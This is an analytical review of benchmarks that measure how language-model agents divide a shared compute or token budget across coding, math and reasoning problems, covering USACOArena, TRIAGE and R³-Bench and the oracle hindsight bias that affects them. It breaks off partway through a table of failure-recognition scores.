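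GPT-5-Codex left about three quarters of its credits unspent, partly because it used fewer tokens per problem than Gemini. The two models paid the same price per token, but on the Bronze problem that both solved to qualify for the December contest, Gemini used 373,000 credits and GPT-5-Codex used 27,000. Price differences matter more for other models. Output tokens cost about 14 times as much for Claude Sonnet 4 as for DeepSeek-V3.1, so Claude could generate far fewer of them with the same credits.

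Most of Gemini's lead came from the US Open, the hardest of the four contests, where it averaged 14.6 points and GPT-5-Codex averaged 3.0. GPT-5-Codex never scored below 3 in any contest, so it must have scored exactly 3 in all five US Open runs. Gemini's lowest score in any contest was 4, so it must have won all five. In the other three contests, Gemini averaged about 14 points to GPT-5-Codex's 12 and won nine runs to six. If the two agents were evenly matched, Gemini would win at least nine of 15 runs about 30% of the time. Repeated runs of a contest also use the same problems, so the ranking is based on only four sets of twelve problems.

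### How well the models chose their problems

In a passage on self-assessment, Zhou and colleagues criticise models at both ends of the ranking. They write that weaker models wasted resources on problems far beyond their ability and missed points on easier ones, while Gemini could solve some Platinum problems but kept to safer ones worth fewer points. The passage doesn't give counts of which problems each model chose, but other figures in the paper help to check both claims.

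Qwen3-235B fits the description of the weaker models. It solved an easy Bronze problem in every qualifying round for 0.1 to 0.5 million credits. In the contests, it used about 7 million credits per point, compared with about 1 million for Gemini. It also spent 560,000 credits per contest on hints, which means it bought at least 370 of them, and still scored 1.6. This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' statement that agents consistently failed to buy hints even when hopelessly stuck, which they attribute to a lack of self-awareness. The two leading models did buy only a handful.

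DeepSeek-V3.1 did almost the reverse. It also solved an easy Bronze problem in every qualifying round, yet in the contests it used only about 1% of its budget and averaged 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute such scores to weak ability. But DeepSeek-V3.1 could solve at least one problem and had about 99% of its credits left, so it probably stopped too soon, unless a technical fault ended its runs.

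The researchers also ran Gemini on each problem separately, with a limit of about 10 million credits. The results allow a rough estimate of what Gemini could have scored if it had spent its contest budget only on problems it could solve.

| Contest | Points for problems solved separately | Credits those problems used (millions) | Average score in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 34 | 14.1 | about 14 (with January) |
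| January 2025 | 29 | 8.1 | about 14 (with December) |
| February 2025 | 17 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| US Open 2025 | 17 | 15.2 | 14.6 |

All four totals fit within 20 million credits. An agent that knew these results in advance would have averaged about 24 points, while Gemini averaged 14. Wang and colleagues point out in *R³-Bench* that USACOArena doesn't compare how agents allocate their budget with their ability on single tasks. This table is only a partial substitute for that comparison. Each problem had one run, so some successes may have been lucky. Calls may also use more credits in a contest if the model has to reread a longer history.

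Nearly all of the gap is in December and January. Gemini had solved one Platinum problem from each of these contests separately, using 0.57 and 0.74 million credits. That is less than 4% of the budget for ten points. Its best score in any contest was 19, so it always missed at least 15 of the points it had shown it could earn in December and at least 10 in January. This supports the claim that Gemini, the supposedly aggressive agent, made poor use of its ability on hard problems.

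The instructions may partly explain this. The researchers told the models their goal was to "solve as many problems as possible", but ranked them by points. A model that took the instructions literally would attempt Bronze and Silver problems first.

In one variation on the February contest, the researchers made each Gold problem worth 100 points and each Platinum problem worth 1,000. Over three runs, Gemini averaged 19.7 points and GPT-5-Codex averaged 16.3. Their three-run totals, 59 and 49 points, were less than the value of one Gold problem, so neither model solved a Gold or Platinum problem despite the larger rewards. Gemini had solved two of the contest's three Gold problems when it attempted them separately, one of them on its first submission.

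Zhou and colleagues also varied the budget. In the February contest, Gemini scored 13.2 with the normal budget, 8.3 with half of it and 13.0 with double. They concluded that the best agents are limited by capability, not budget. But the problems Gemini had solved separately in that contest were worth 17 points and took a total of 4.9 million credits, about half of the reduced budget. Poor allocation therefore probably explains part of the drop to 8.3.

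### Whether GPT-5-Codex was averse to risk

Zhou and colleagues attribute GPT-5-Codex's second place to a risk-averse approach in which it attempted only problems it was confident of solving. Risk aversion in the economic sense is a poor explanation, because a failed attempt could not lower its score, and the roughly 15 million credits it had left at the end could only help it break a tie.

GPT-5-Codex may have misread the rules. The researchers first explained that penalties affect only the tie-break, and that solving problems matters much more than saving credits. But in the list of rules that followed, they gave the penalty for a rejected submission as "100 points", next to values of 1 to 10 points for solved problems. A model that thought a rejection took 100 points off its score would need a 91% chance of success to justify submitting a Platinum solution, and 99% for a Bronze one. There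 is no direct evidence that GPT-5-Codex made this mistake, and Gemini had the same instructions. Low confidence is another possible explanation, but the researchers did not ask the models to estimate their chances.

The environment may also have made GPT-5-Codex more cautious. OpenAI built the model for its own coding tools, and its *Introducing upgrades to Codex* recommends the model only for coding tasks in Codex or similar environments. The *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025), also from OpenAI, adds that the model needs very different prompts from GPT-5 and that too much prompting can reduce its quality. In USACOArena, the model had to follow a long list of rules and reply with one structured action at a time.

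The researchers tested this indirectly with two sets of matches on the US Open problems. In the first, GPT-5-Codex played the general-purpose GPT-5. In the second, it played a version of itself running in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent.

| Match | Agent | Problems attempted (total over all runs) | Precision | Credits (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5 | 26 | 12.9% | 14 | 20.3 |
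| First | GPT-5-Codex | 16 | 68.2% | 8 | 8.0 |
| Second | GPT-5-Codex | 16 | 44.4% | 4 | 5.0 |
| Second | GPT-5-Codex in Codex CLI | 21 | 52.4% | 15 | 9.5 |

In Codex CLI, GPT-5-Codex attempted more problems, used almost four times as many credits and nearly doubled its score. The samples are small, but a change this large suggests that its caution depended at least partly on the harness, not only on the model.

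Like Gemini, GPT-5 had low precision and spent heavily, but it scored well above Gemini's 14.6 on the same problems. Zhou and colleagues chose GPT-5-Codex to represent the GPT-5 family in the main comparison because OpenAI had optimised it for agentic coding. If they had chosen GPT-5, OpenAI's entry might have been the aggressive one and might have won. They suggest that specialised training made GPT-5-Codex more reliable but less willing to try uncertain problems. That is plausible, since a software engineer has good reason not to submit code that may be broken, but the effects of training can't be separated from those of an unfamiliar environment in these matches.

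The researchers also argue that the profiles are intrinsic to the models because changing the prompt made little difference, but the scores they give are for Gemini, which was already aggressive. An explicitly aggressive prompt raised its February average from 13.2 to 14.7, and the problems it had solved separately in that contest were worth only 17, so it had little room to improve. Giving the same prompt to GPT-5-Codex would be a better test.

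Another experiment with teams of Codex agents suggests that instructions can greatly affect performance. One team ran as many agents in parallel as it could and scored 3, because the agents spent so much of the budget communicating with one another. A second team worked cautiously and in sequence, and scored 8 in 300 minutes. A third adjusted its approach to the remaining budget and reached the same score much faster.

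### What a score of 29 can show

GPT-5-Codex's best score was 29, and Gemini's was 19. An agent can score at most 24 without solving a Platinum problem, so GPT-5-Codex must have solved at least one. Zhou and colleagues say the top agents usually scored around 15, although GPT-5-Codex's overall average was 9.4. They infer from the 29 that GPT-5-Codex could do much better and that the bottleneck was "purely strategic".

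A rare success could also be luck. GPT-5-Codex would solve a certain Platinum problem in about one run out of ten if it attempted the problem in only a tenth of its runs and succeeded in 90% of those attempts, or if it attempted the problem in every run and succeeded 10% of the time. In the first case it would be under-attempting, but in the second a better choice of problems would not help. Running GPT-5-Codex repeatedly on single problems could show which case is closer to the truth, but the researchers ran single problems only with Gemini.

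Differences between contests also widen the gap between the best score and the average. Gemini's separate runs suggest that far more points were within reach in the December and January contests than in the US Open. A high score on an easier contest wouldn't show that GPT-5-Codex could have scored above 3 on the US Open. Its averages of 8.0 and 5.0 in the later matches are better evidence.

GPT-5-Codex's February results also varied a great deal. It averaged 12.0 points in the main experiment. When the researchers changed one rule at a time, with three runs for each change, it averaged much less:

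| Change to the February contest | GPT-5-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Half the budget | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Double the budget | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| Free tests | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Free hints | 3.7 | 12.0 |

A larger budget or free hints should not lower a model's score by eight points, so either its 12.0 average was lucky or something else differed between the experiments. If its usual score on this contest is nearer 4, it looks more like a weaker contestant in this environment than a stronger problem-solver held back by caution.

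### Two copies of the same model

Zhou and colleagues also ran nine matches between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The copies had the same instructions and budget, but their scores varied widely and they rarely tied. Using more credits did not reliably lead to a higher score. The models sampled their words with some randomness, so small early differences could lead to quite different contests.

The researchers trace much of the variation to a "First-Move Effect". In what they call a "Success Loop", a copy that happened to start with a problem it could solve gained points and went on to take calculated risks on harder problems. In a "Panic Loop", a copy that started with a problem it could not solve often used up much of its budget and then became too conservative. They report a high correlation between the first problem's outcome and how the copies diverged, but they give no figure, and their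 detailed example comes from one match.

Some correlation would appear even if an early failure had no effect on how cautious the model was later. A copy that solves its first problem already has points, and one that spends credits on an impossible problem has fewer left for the rest. To test whether failure itself makes the model cautious, researchers could choose the first problem at random, then compare copies with the same credits and the same problems left.

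An earlier version of *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* also describes Gemini 2.5 Pro alternating between submitting in bursts and exploring sparingly. "Aggressive" therefore describes the model's average behaviour under these conditions, and a single run could look quite different.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced both of those in the contest. OpenAI shut down GPT-5-Codex on July 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. An archived model profile, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, lists December 1, 2026 as Google's shutdown date for that model. Researchers can therefore no longer repeat the original comparison through the companies' standard services, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of USACOArena with newer models.

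The scores also poorly reflected what the best systems of the time could do. Zhou and colleagues used USACO problems because they considered official ICPC problems too hard for current models. But in September 2025, an OpenAI entry that combined GPT-5 with an experimental model solved all twelve problems in that year's ICPC, eleven of them with its first answer, as Willison noted.

A new version of the experiment would probably need harder problems or a much smaller budget. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra get full marks on Vals AI's olympiad problems and would probably solve most of a USACO contest. If the budget let them attempt every problem, the contest would show little about how they choose which ones to attempt.

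## Dividing one budget among several tasks

Running Gemini 2.5 Pro separately on each USACOArena problem gave a rough estimate of what it could have scored by choosing problems better. Two 2026 benchmarks, *TRIAGE* and *R³-Bench*, measure models against this kind of estimate. Both first run a model on each problem separately, then give it several problems with one shared budget and compare its score with that of an oracle given the separate results. In *TRIAGE* the model commits to a complete plan before it starts, while in *R³-Bench* it can change course as it works through the problems. Most models scored well below the oracle on both benchmarks, partly because the oracle had results that the models lacked.

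### A complete plan before any work

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta took 1,299 problems from AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects). They divided the problems into 45 pools, most of which had 30 problems. They tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. From Anthropic, Google and OpenAI they used only smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, so the results may not hold for those companies' strongest models.

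Each model first attempted every problem once, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then gave the model all the problems in a pool and a budget equal to half the tokens it had used on them. Each problem was worth one point. The model's plan was an ordered list of problems with a token allowance for each. A program scored the plan by looking up the recorded results.

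The program scored every plan under two rules. Under the advisory rule, a problem uses as many tokens as it did in the recorded run, whatever the plan allowed. Under the binding rule, a problem uses exactly its allowance, and it earns a point only if the recorded run succeeded and the allowance covered that run's tokens. For example, suppose a plan allows 3,000 tokens for a problem that the model solved with 4,000. The plan earns a point and uses 4,000 tokens under the advisory rule, but earns no point and uses 3,000 under the binding rule. Under both rules, scoring stops at the first problem that no longer fits in the budget.

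To compare pools of different difficulty, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta calculated two reference scores. The oracle knows every recorded result, so it takes the problems the model solved, cheapest first, until the budget runs out. The random reference is the average score of 1,000 random orders of the pool under the advisory rule. If the plan scores *V* points, then

efficiency = (*V* − *V*random) / (*V*oracle − *V*random)

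regret = (*V*oracle − *V*) / *V*oracle.

Suppose random orders average 6 points, the oracle scores 12 and the plan scores 7. The plan's efficiency is 1/6, or 0.17, and its regret is 5/12, or 0.42. A plan with an efficiency of 1 matches the oracle, one with 0 matches the random average, and one with a negative value does worse than random.

### Reasonable lists with poor token estimates

Averaged over all 30 configurations and four sources, efficiency was 0.10 and regret was 0.50 under the advisory rule, compared with −0.60 and 0.88 under the binding rule. These averages imply that random orders earned roughly 45% of the oracle's points, so under the advisory rule the models chose and ordered problems only slightly better than a random shuffle would.

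The averages hide large differences. The table shows advisory efficiency for some of the configurations, each with one plan per pool.

| Configuration | AIME | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, standard | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, extended reasoning | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
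| DeepSeek V3, extended reasoning | 0.69 | 0.44 | −0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 Mini, standard | 0.12 | −0.19 | −0.15 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, standard | −0.51 | −0.94 | −0.28 | −0.36 |

GLM 5.1 captured most of the available gain on every source. However, in this mode it had solved only about 9% of the problems it chose when given a full budget, so its scores depend on finding a few easy problems in each pool. Extended reasoning generally helped models solve more problems but did not consistently help them plan.

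The models showed some ability to choose which problems to skip. Under the advisory rule, the average plan reached 42% of a pool before the budget ran out, and the model had solved about 40% of those problems. The plan left out 31% of the pool, and the model had solved only about a quarter of those problems. The remaining problems were in the plan but came too late to be reached.

The low scores under the binding rule came instead from allowances that were too small. In the plans that Al Nazi and Roy Dipta examined, 80% of the chosen problems had an allowance smaller than their recorded usage, typically by a factor of four. To measure the effect on scores, they changed only the allowances and kept each plan's problems, order and total budget the same.

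| How the budget was divided (1,143 plans) | Efficiency | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own allowances, binding | −0.57 | – |
| An equal share for each chosen problem, binding | −0.13 | 57% |
| Recorded cost plus 20%, binding | 0.12 | 89% |
| Advisory rule | 0.21 | 100% |

Giving each problem an equal share of the budget worked much better than using the models' own estimates, even though it requires no knowledge of the problems. This is probably in part because an equal split uses the whole budget. Under the binding rule, only 2% of problems came after a plan had run out, so the models' low estimates probably left much of the budget unassigned.

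The binding scores need two qualifications. First, the models had to estimate the tokens each problem would require, but weren't warned that an allowance slightly below the recorded token use would earn nothing. They therefore had no clear reason to add a safety margin, and might have planned differently if they had known the rule. Second, the random reference always uses the advisory rule, so each problem in a random order gets exactly the tokens it needs. An efficiency of −0.60 therefore doesn't mean that the models planned worse than a random planner bound by the same rule. For example, if random orders average 6 points and the oracle scores 12, a plan that earns nothing has an efficiency of −1.

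Attempting problems that were too hard doesn't fully explain the low estimates. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta had ten configurations make new plans for pools containing only problems they had already solved. Binding efficiency was negative in 66 of 71 pools, with a median of −1.69, compared with −0.92 for the same configurations on ordinary pools. A random order earns more when every problem is solvable, so a plan that earns little falls further below it, and the lower median is therefore not evidence of worse planning.

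On these pools, the best plan starts with the problems that need the fewest tokens. Given two problems, the models put the one needing fewer tokens first 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were therefore weak at ranking problems by token use as well as at estimating how many tokens each would need.

To test whether models would keep to a small allowance if they knew about it, the researchers told three models to finish each problem within their own allowance. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 37% of problems, GLM 5.1 on 16% and Kimi K2.5 on 6%. So the allowances were usually unrealistic even when the models were told to keep to them.

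### Questions without an answer

To test whether models avoid impossible tasks, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta replaced between a quarter and all of the questions in some pools with ones that lacked the information needed to answer them. They gave the models a budget equal to the full recorded cost of the pool and checked which questions each model left out of its plan.

Each of the 30 configurations left between 0% and 76% of the unanswerable science questions out of its plan, and six left out fewer than 10%. About 51% of the tokens in the plans went to unanswerable questions. These questions made up 62.5% of the pools on average, so an even split would have wasted only a little more. Even when every question was unanswerable, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b assigned tokens to nearly all of them.

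Across the ten models tested in both modes, extended reasoning raised the share of unanswerable questions left out from 26% to 47%. A model could raise this share by leaving out everything, so the researchers also calculated a score: the share of unanswerable questions left out plus the share of answerable ones included, minus one. A model that treats both kinds alike scores 0, and a model that separates them perfectly scores 1. Extended reasoning raised the score in all ten models, from 0.14 to 0.45 on average. In standard mode, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B left out the most unanswerable questions (76%) but scored only 0.20 because it also left out many answerable ones.

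Earlier work found that training models to reason made them less willing to abstain from single questions. The results may disagree because planning a whole pool of tasks is different from deciding whether to answer one question. With the full budget, a model has enough tokens for every problem, so under the advisory rule it loses no points by including an impossible one. These tests therefore don't show how many impossible problems the same model would attempt if tokens were short.

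### Points that only hindsight can win

An oracle that knows the results in advance can choose the attempts that happen to succeed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of ten tasks, and its budget covers any five of them. It can expect to solve 2.5, however well it plans.

Now let an oracle see the results of one run on all ten tasks and choose five afterwards. It scores 5 if at least five tasks succeeded, and otherwise scores the number that did. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of success and failure. The oracle falls one point short in 210 of them, two short in 120, three short in 45, four short in 10 and five short in one. Its expected score is therefore

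5 − (210 + 2 × 120 + 3 × 45 + 4 × 10 + 5) / 1,024 ≈ 4.4.

A planner that knew its exact chance of solving each task would have a regret of 0.43 against this oracle. Its efficiency would be 0, because a random order also solves 2.5 tasks on average. The average advisory scores in *TRIAGE* were a regret of 0.50 and an efficiency of 0.10. If the recorded results had been coin flips, those scores would not be evidence that the models planned badly.

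This bias is known from research on choosing among algorithms. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, studied logic-solving programs that make random choices. The usual oracle ran every program once on each problem and took the fastest time. Several copies of one program would therefore appear to beat a single copy, because the oracle picks the luckiest run. On one set of problems, the bias inflated the possible gain from choosing the best program by about 15%.

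An oracle can overstate how well a system could do by choosing among language models. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question. If their attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 65% of the time, and many oracles would count that full 65% as achievable. But a system that must pick one model before seeing any answers can't do better than 10%.

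*TRIAGE* is exposed to this bias because its oracle relies on one recorded run per problem. However, when Al Nazi and Roy Dipta repeated the runs, all three attempts had the same outcome for 83% of problems. A problem with solve probability *p* gives mixed results in three attempts with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is 75% when *p* is 50%. The 17% with mixed results would fit a pool of 30 problems in which about seven had a 50% chance of being solved and the rest had certain outcomes. If each attempt used one-fifteenth of the budget, a planner that knew every solve probability in such a pool would fall short of the oracle by less than 9%.

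Hindsight therefore probably explains only a small part of the average regret of 0.50. It could matter more in pools where a model succeeds mostly by luck, as it might by guessing on multiple-choice science questions. The records can also understate what a model can solve. In a small experiment with two AIME pools for each of three models, new runs beat the oracle in three of the six pools. For most models in standard mode, the original runs stopped after 4,096 tokens on everything except code, so some recorded failures may have been unfinished answers.

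Several *TRIAGE* findings don't depend on a fair oracle. The models' small average advantage over random orders comes from a fair comparison, because the plans and the random orders used the same records and both were made without knowledge of them. The equal-share test's 57% recovery is fair too, because it compares three scores for the same plans, and within a pool the oracle's score cancels out. The 89% recovery uses hindsight about costs, but token use on a problem varied by only about 13% between runs.

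A fairer oracle would use one set of runs to choose tasks and another to score them. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter version that counts a success only if it occurs in two independent runs. In the example with ten tasks, this oracle's expected score would be about 2.5 successes, the same as the informed planner's. It would underestimate success on more reliable tasks, counting a task with a 90% chance of success only 81% of the time.

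### Six problems under one budget

In *R³-Bench*, published in August 2026, Wang and colleagues let models work on the problems as they divide the budget. They built 50 contests each in olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning puzzles. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. They judged difficulty by how much three reference models wrote when solving the problems without a limit. The models being tested don't see the difficulty labels.

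The main comparison covered six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the text-only setting, a model answers all six problems without tools, and the budget limits its output tokens. In the agentic setting, it works in a command-line environment, and the budget limits actions such as running code, compiling and testing.

Wang and colleagues set each model's budget as a share of the tokens it had used on whole contests without a limit, 20% under strong pressure and 80% under moderate pressure. This adjusts for differences in how much models normally write, but it produces some odd budgets. Under strong pressure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 15,500 tokens for six puzzles, while GPT-5.5, which ran without extended reasoning, had 36 tokens.

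The agentic budgets are also hard to interpret, because agents could reason in their messages and write down answers without using an action. Under strong pressure, they had one to three actions for six mathematics problems or puzzles. With a single action, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 4.46 of six mathematics problems on average, so it must have solved most of them without using an action. Such a contest is weak evidence of how an agent divides its actions. The coding contests are more informative, because agents had two to eight actions and more reason to compile and test their programs.

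For comparison, the researchers ran each problem separately at five budget levels, five times per level. They describe the oracle as choosing one level for each problem, or skipping it, to maximise the total of the observed success rates within the contest budget. The oracle scored higher than the model in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied with it in the other, Opus's mathematics contests with one action.

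The table gives the number of problems solved out of six, averaged over the three subjects, with the oracle's score after the slash.

| Model | Text only, strong pressure | Text only, moderate pressure | Agentic, strong pressure | Agentic, moderate pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 4.8 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 4.2 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.6 / 3.6 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 5.3 |
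| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 4.3 | 4.1 / 5.1 |
| Hy-3 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 4.2 | 1.3 / 3.2 | 1.2 / 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 / 1.5 | 2.2 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 4.6 / 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 4.2 | 3.5 / 4.0 | 4.8 / 5.1 |

Tencent's Hy-3 stands out. In the agentic setting, it solved slightly fewer problems when its budget was four times as large.

The long prompt is not the main cause of these gaps. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave two of the models all six problems and a generous budget, but asked them to solve only one. Their accuracy was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone.

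### How much hindsight the second oracle has

An oracle that uses success rates from five runs still benefits from hindsight, but less than one that uses a single result. In the example with ten coin-flip tasks, if it picks the five tasks with the highest success rates over five runs each, those rates add up to about 3.3 on average. This is still above the true 2.5, but closer to it than the earlier 4.4.

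In *R³-Bench*, the oracle can also pick the budget level at which the model happened to do best on each problem. If a problem has a 50% chance of success at all five levels, the best of the five observed rates averages 75%. This inflation can add at most about a quarter of a solved problem for each of the six problems, or about 1.5 in total. It usually adds less, because the budget restricts the choice and many problems are almost always or almost never solved. The agentic gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 for Opus and Qwen under moderate pressure could be largely due to this inflation, but Hy-3's gap of 2.8 could not.

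*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Its oracle used the same samples to choose how many answers to sample for each science question and to score the results. The possible gain appeared to be 14 percentage points for one small model and 17 for another, but after allowing for hindsight, the paper estimates the likely gain at 10 to 12 points and 11 to 14 points. The bias shrinks as results become more certain. In Chen's *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), two of the three models solved 96.1% of a set of mathematics problems. Crediting any correct answer from a group of these models, instead of the best single model for each problem, added only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

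The oracle in *R³-Bench* appears to have had more hindsight than its description implies. Under strong pressure, the lowest budget level for a problem is a quarter of the contest budget, so the budget covers at most four problems. Yet three of the oracle's published text-only scores are above 4, the highest at 4.30. The oracle's scores also end in an odd digit less often than expected. An average of five-run success rates over 50 contests, rounded to two decimals, should do so about 40% of the time, but only eight of the 72 scores do. That pattern would arise if most scores were calculated by counting each problem as either solved or unsolved.

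Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting observed successes whose actual costs fit the budget. With 25 runs per problem to choose from, this oracle's expected score on the ten coin flips would be the full 5. Until they clarify which method produced the scores, the size of the gaps is weak evidence of how much better a model could have done.

The comparison with an equal split has the same weakness, because it counts a problem as solved if any of its 25 separate runs succeeded within a sixth of the contest budget. If every run stayed within that limit, a problem with a 10% chance of success would count as solved 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues report in the abstract that this equal split beat three of the six models' own allocations under moderate pressure in the text-only setting, but they name four in the results: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2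 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both numbers probably overstate how often a real equal split would win. The equal-share test in *TRIAGE* is better evidence, because it does not count a success found among many runs.

### How the agents used up their budgets

The clearest evidence of poor allocation in *R³-Bench* comes from comparing problems within the same contest, which requires no oracle. In the text-only setting, all six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first, under both levels of pressure. The order was random, so later problems were no harder on average. The first problem took up between 20.5% and 52.9% of a model's output under strong pressure and between 16.9% and 23.5% under moderate pressure, while an equal share would be 16.7%.

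The models seem to have worked through the problems in the order listed until they were low on tokens. This order would be harmless for a model that could not tell which problems were easier, but a model that could tell should have started with the easy problems, which made up half of each contest. Between 41% and 75% of the models' output went to problems they got wrong.

To find out why agents missed problems that the oracle had selected, ten annotators read all 18,000 contest transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They assigned one main cause to each miss. The table shows the most common cause for each model in the agentic setting.

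| Model | Strong pressure | Moderate pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Spent budget on other problems (42%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| Hy-3 | Spent budget on other problems (95%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Spent budget on other problems (66%) | Stopped after partial progress (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spent budget on other problems (59%) | Four causes with 25% each |
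| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Failed to submit the answer properly (27%) | Stopped after partial progress (67%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Started the problem too late (40%) | Started the problem too late (43%) |

In one coding contest, DeepSeek-V4-Chat spent its entire budget of ten actions writing, repairing and testing a program for a single problem. It failed that problem and never opened the other five, although it had solved four of them in separate runs using two actions each. The failed problem was one of the easy ones, so an overambitious choice doesn't explain the result. The agent kept responding to the latest error without checking whether its next action would be more useful on another problem.

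Under moderate pressure, many agents made the opposite mistake. They quit partway through a problem they had solved in separate runs, without submitting an answer. The labels are imperfect because only one person read each transcript and the oracle's hindsight affects which failures counted as misses. An agent in a contest will sometimes fail a problem that the model solves half the time, even if it gives the problem enough budget. But bad luck on a finished attempt can't explain the cases labeled as stopping after partial progress, because that label required evidence that the agent had submitted no answer.

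Agents also often failed to change their plans in response to what they learned. The annotators looked for cases where an agent adopted a strategy, observed something new, and then made a real change to its target, method or use of the budget. In the agentic setting, they found such changes in 38.5% to 63.4% of transcripts for four models and in none for Hy-3 or GPT-5.5. Across both settings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only model above 50% when they counted only changes that took progress, cost or the remaining budget into account.

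These rates probably understate how often models adapted. The annotators needed an exact quotation to record a change, so a model that wrote little about its reasons would seem not to adapt. This may partly explain GPT-5.5's rate of zero, since its agentic scores under moderate pressure were among the best. An agent with one or two actions also had almost no chance to revise its plan.

### Whether more capable models divide budgets better

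Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's general capability doesn't predict how well it divides a budget. They compared five models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index with the share of the oracle's score that each model missed. The rank correlation averaged −0.29 across the 12 combinations of subject, setting and pressure. A negative correlation means that more capable models missed less, but none of the 12 was statistically significant.

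With five models, however, only a perfect correlation could have been significant at the 5% level; a correlation of −0.90 has a *p*-value of 0.08. The results therefore don't rule out a strong relationship, and some suggest one. In the agentic coding contests, where the limit on actions mattered most, the correlation was −0.80 under strong pressure and −0.90 under moderate pressure.

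## Giving up too late and stopping too early

Some agents in *R³-Bench* spent their whole budget on one problem, while others quit partway through problems they had solved before. Experiments from 2026 show that models misjudge when to abandon a task, both by continuing too long and by stopping too early.

### The stopping rule

An agent should continue with a task if it expects to gain more by finishing than the same budget would earn elsewhere. Suppose it has *R* dollars left, and finishing the current task costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, for a value of *v*. Let *W*(*x*) be the most it can expect to earn from its other tasks with *x* dollars. If it stops, it can expect *W*(*R*). If it continues, it can expect *pv* + *W*(*R* − *c*). It should therefore continue if

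*pv* > *W*(*R*) − *W*(*R* − *c*).

The right-hand side is the loss to the other tasks, which is about *λc* at the shadow price *λ*. The rule leaves out the money already spent on the task because the agent can't recover it whether it stops or continues. An agent that has spent $9 on an issue shouldn't continue at poor odds to avoid wasting the money, or quit at good odds because the issue has already cost too much.

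Past spending can still be evidence about the task, just as a failed attempt is. Suppose that, of issues like this one, the agent fixes 60% with the first $3, another 10% with the next $3, and never fixes the other 30%. If the first $3 runs out without a fix, the agent's chance of succeeding with the next $3 is 10/40, or 25%. At the earlier rate of 0.1 solved issues per dollar, the same $3 could solve 0.3 issues on average elsewhere, compared with 0.25 here, so the agent should stop.

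The agent also doesn't have to commit to the whole remaining run at once. Suppose an issue has a 30% chance of being fixable, a $1 test will reveal whether it is, and the fix then costs $3. Committing the full $4 yields an average of 0.075 fixed issues per dollar, which is too little. If the agent instead runs the test first and continues only if the issue is fixable, it spends $1.90 on average and fixes about 0.16 issues per dollar. The test is worth its $1 price only if the agent will recognise a bad result and stop.

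### Late recognition of failure

Lin and colleagues also used their replayed runs in *BAGEN* to test whether agents recognise that a run is failing. At every turn, the model could either estimate a range for how many more tokens it would need or declare the task impossible. The researchers asked for these estimates during the replay because asking during the original run would have added to the tokens counted for the task.

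Their failure score measures how well a model's "impossible" verdicts match the runs that failed. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of those verdicts that were right and recall is the share of estimates on failing runs that were "impossible".

For runs that succeeded, a separate score rates the predicted range of remaining usage. A range scores zero if it does not contain the actual remaining usage. Otherwise it scores 1 minus the ratio of its width to the actual remaining usage, with a minimum of zero. If the run needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7, while a range of 500 to 1,600 scores zero because it is more than 1,000 tokens wide.

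The table gives each model's failure score, with its success rate on the tasks in brackets. The warehouse has no success rate because the researchers asked whether the agent could reach given targets, half of which were out of reach.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search questions | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% (72%) | 6% (76%) | 16% (56%) | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% (69%) | 0% (71%) | 34% (52%) | 59% |
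| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% (69%) | 0% (54%) | 80% (39%) | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 21% (58%) | 0% (68%) | 33% (35%) | 57% |
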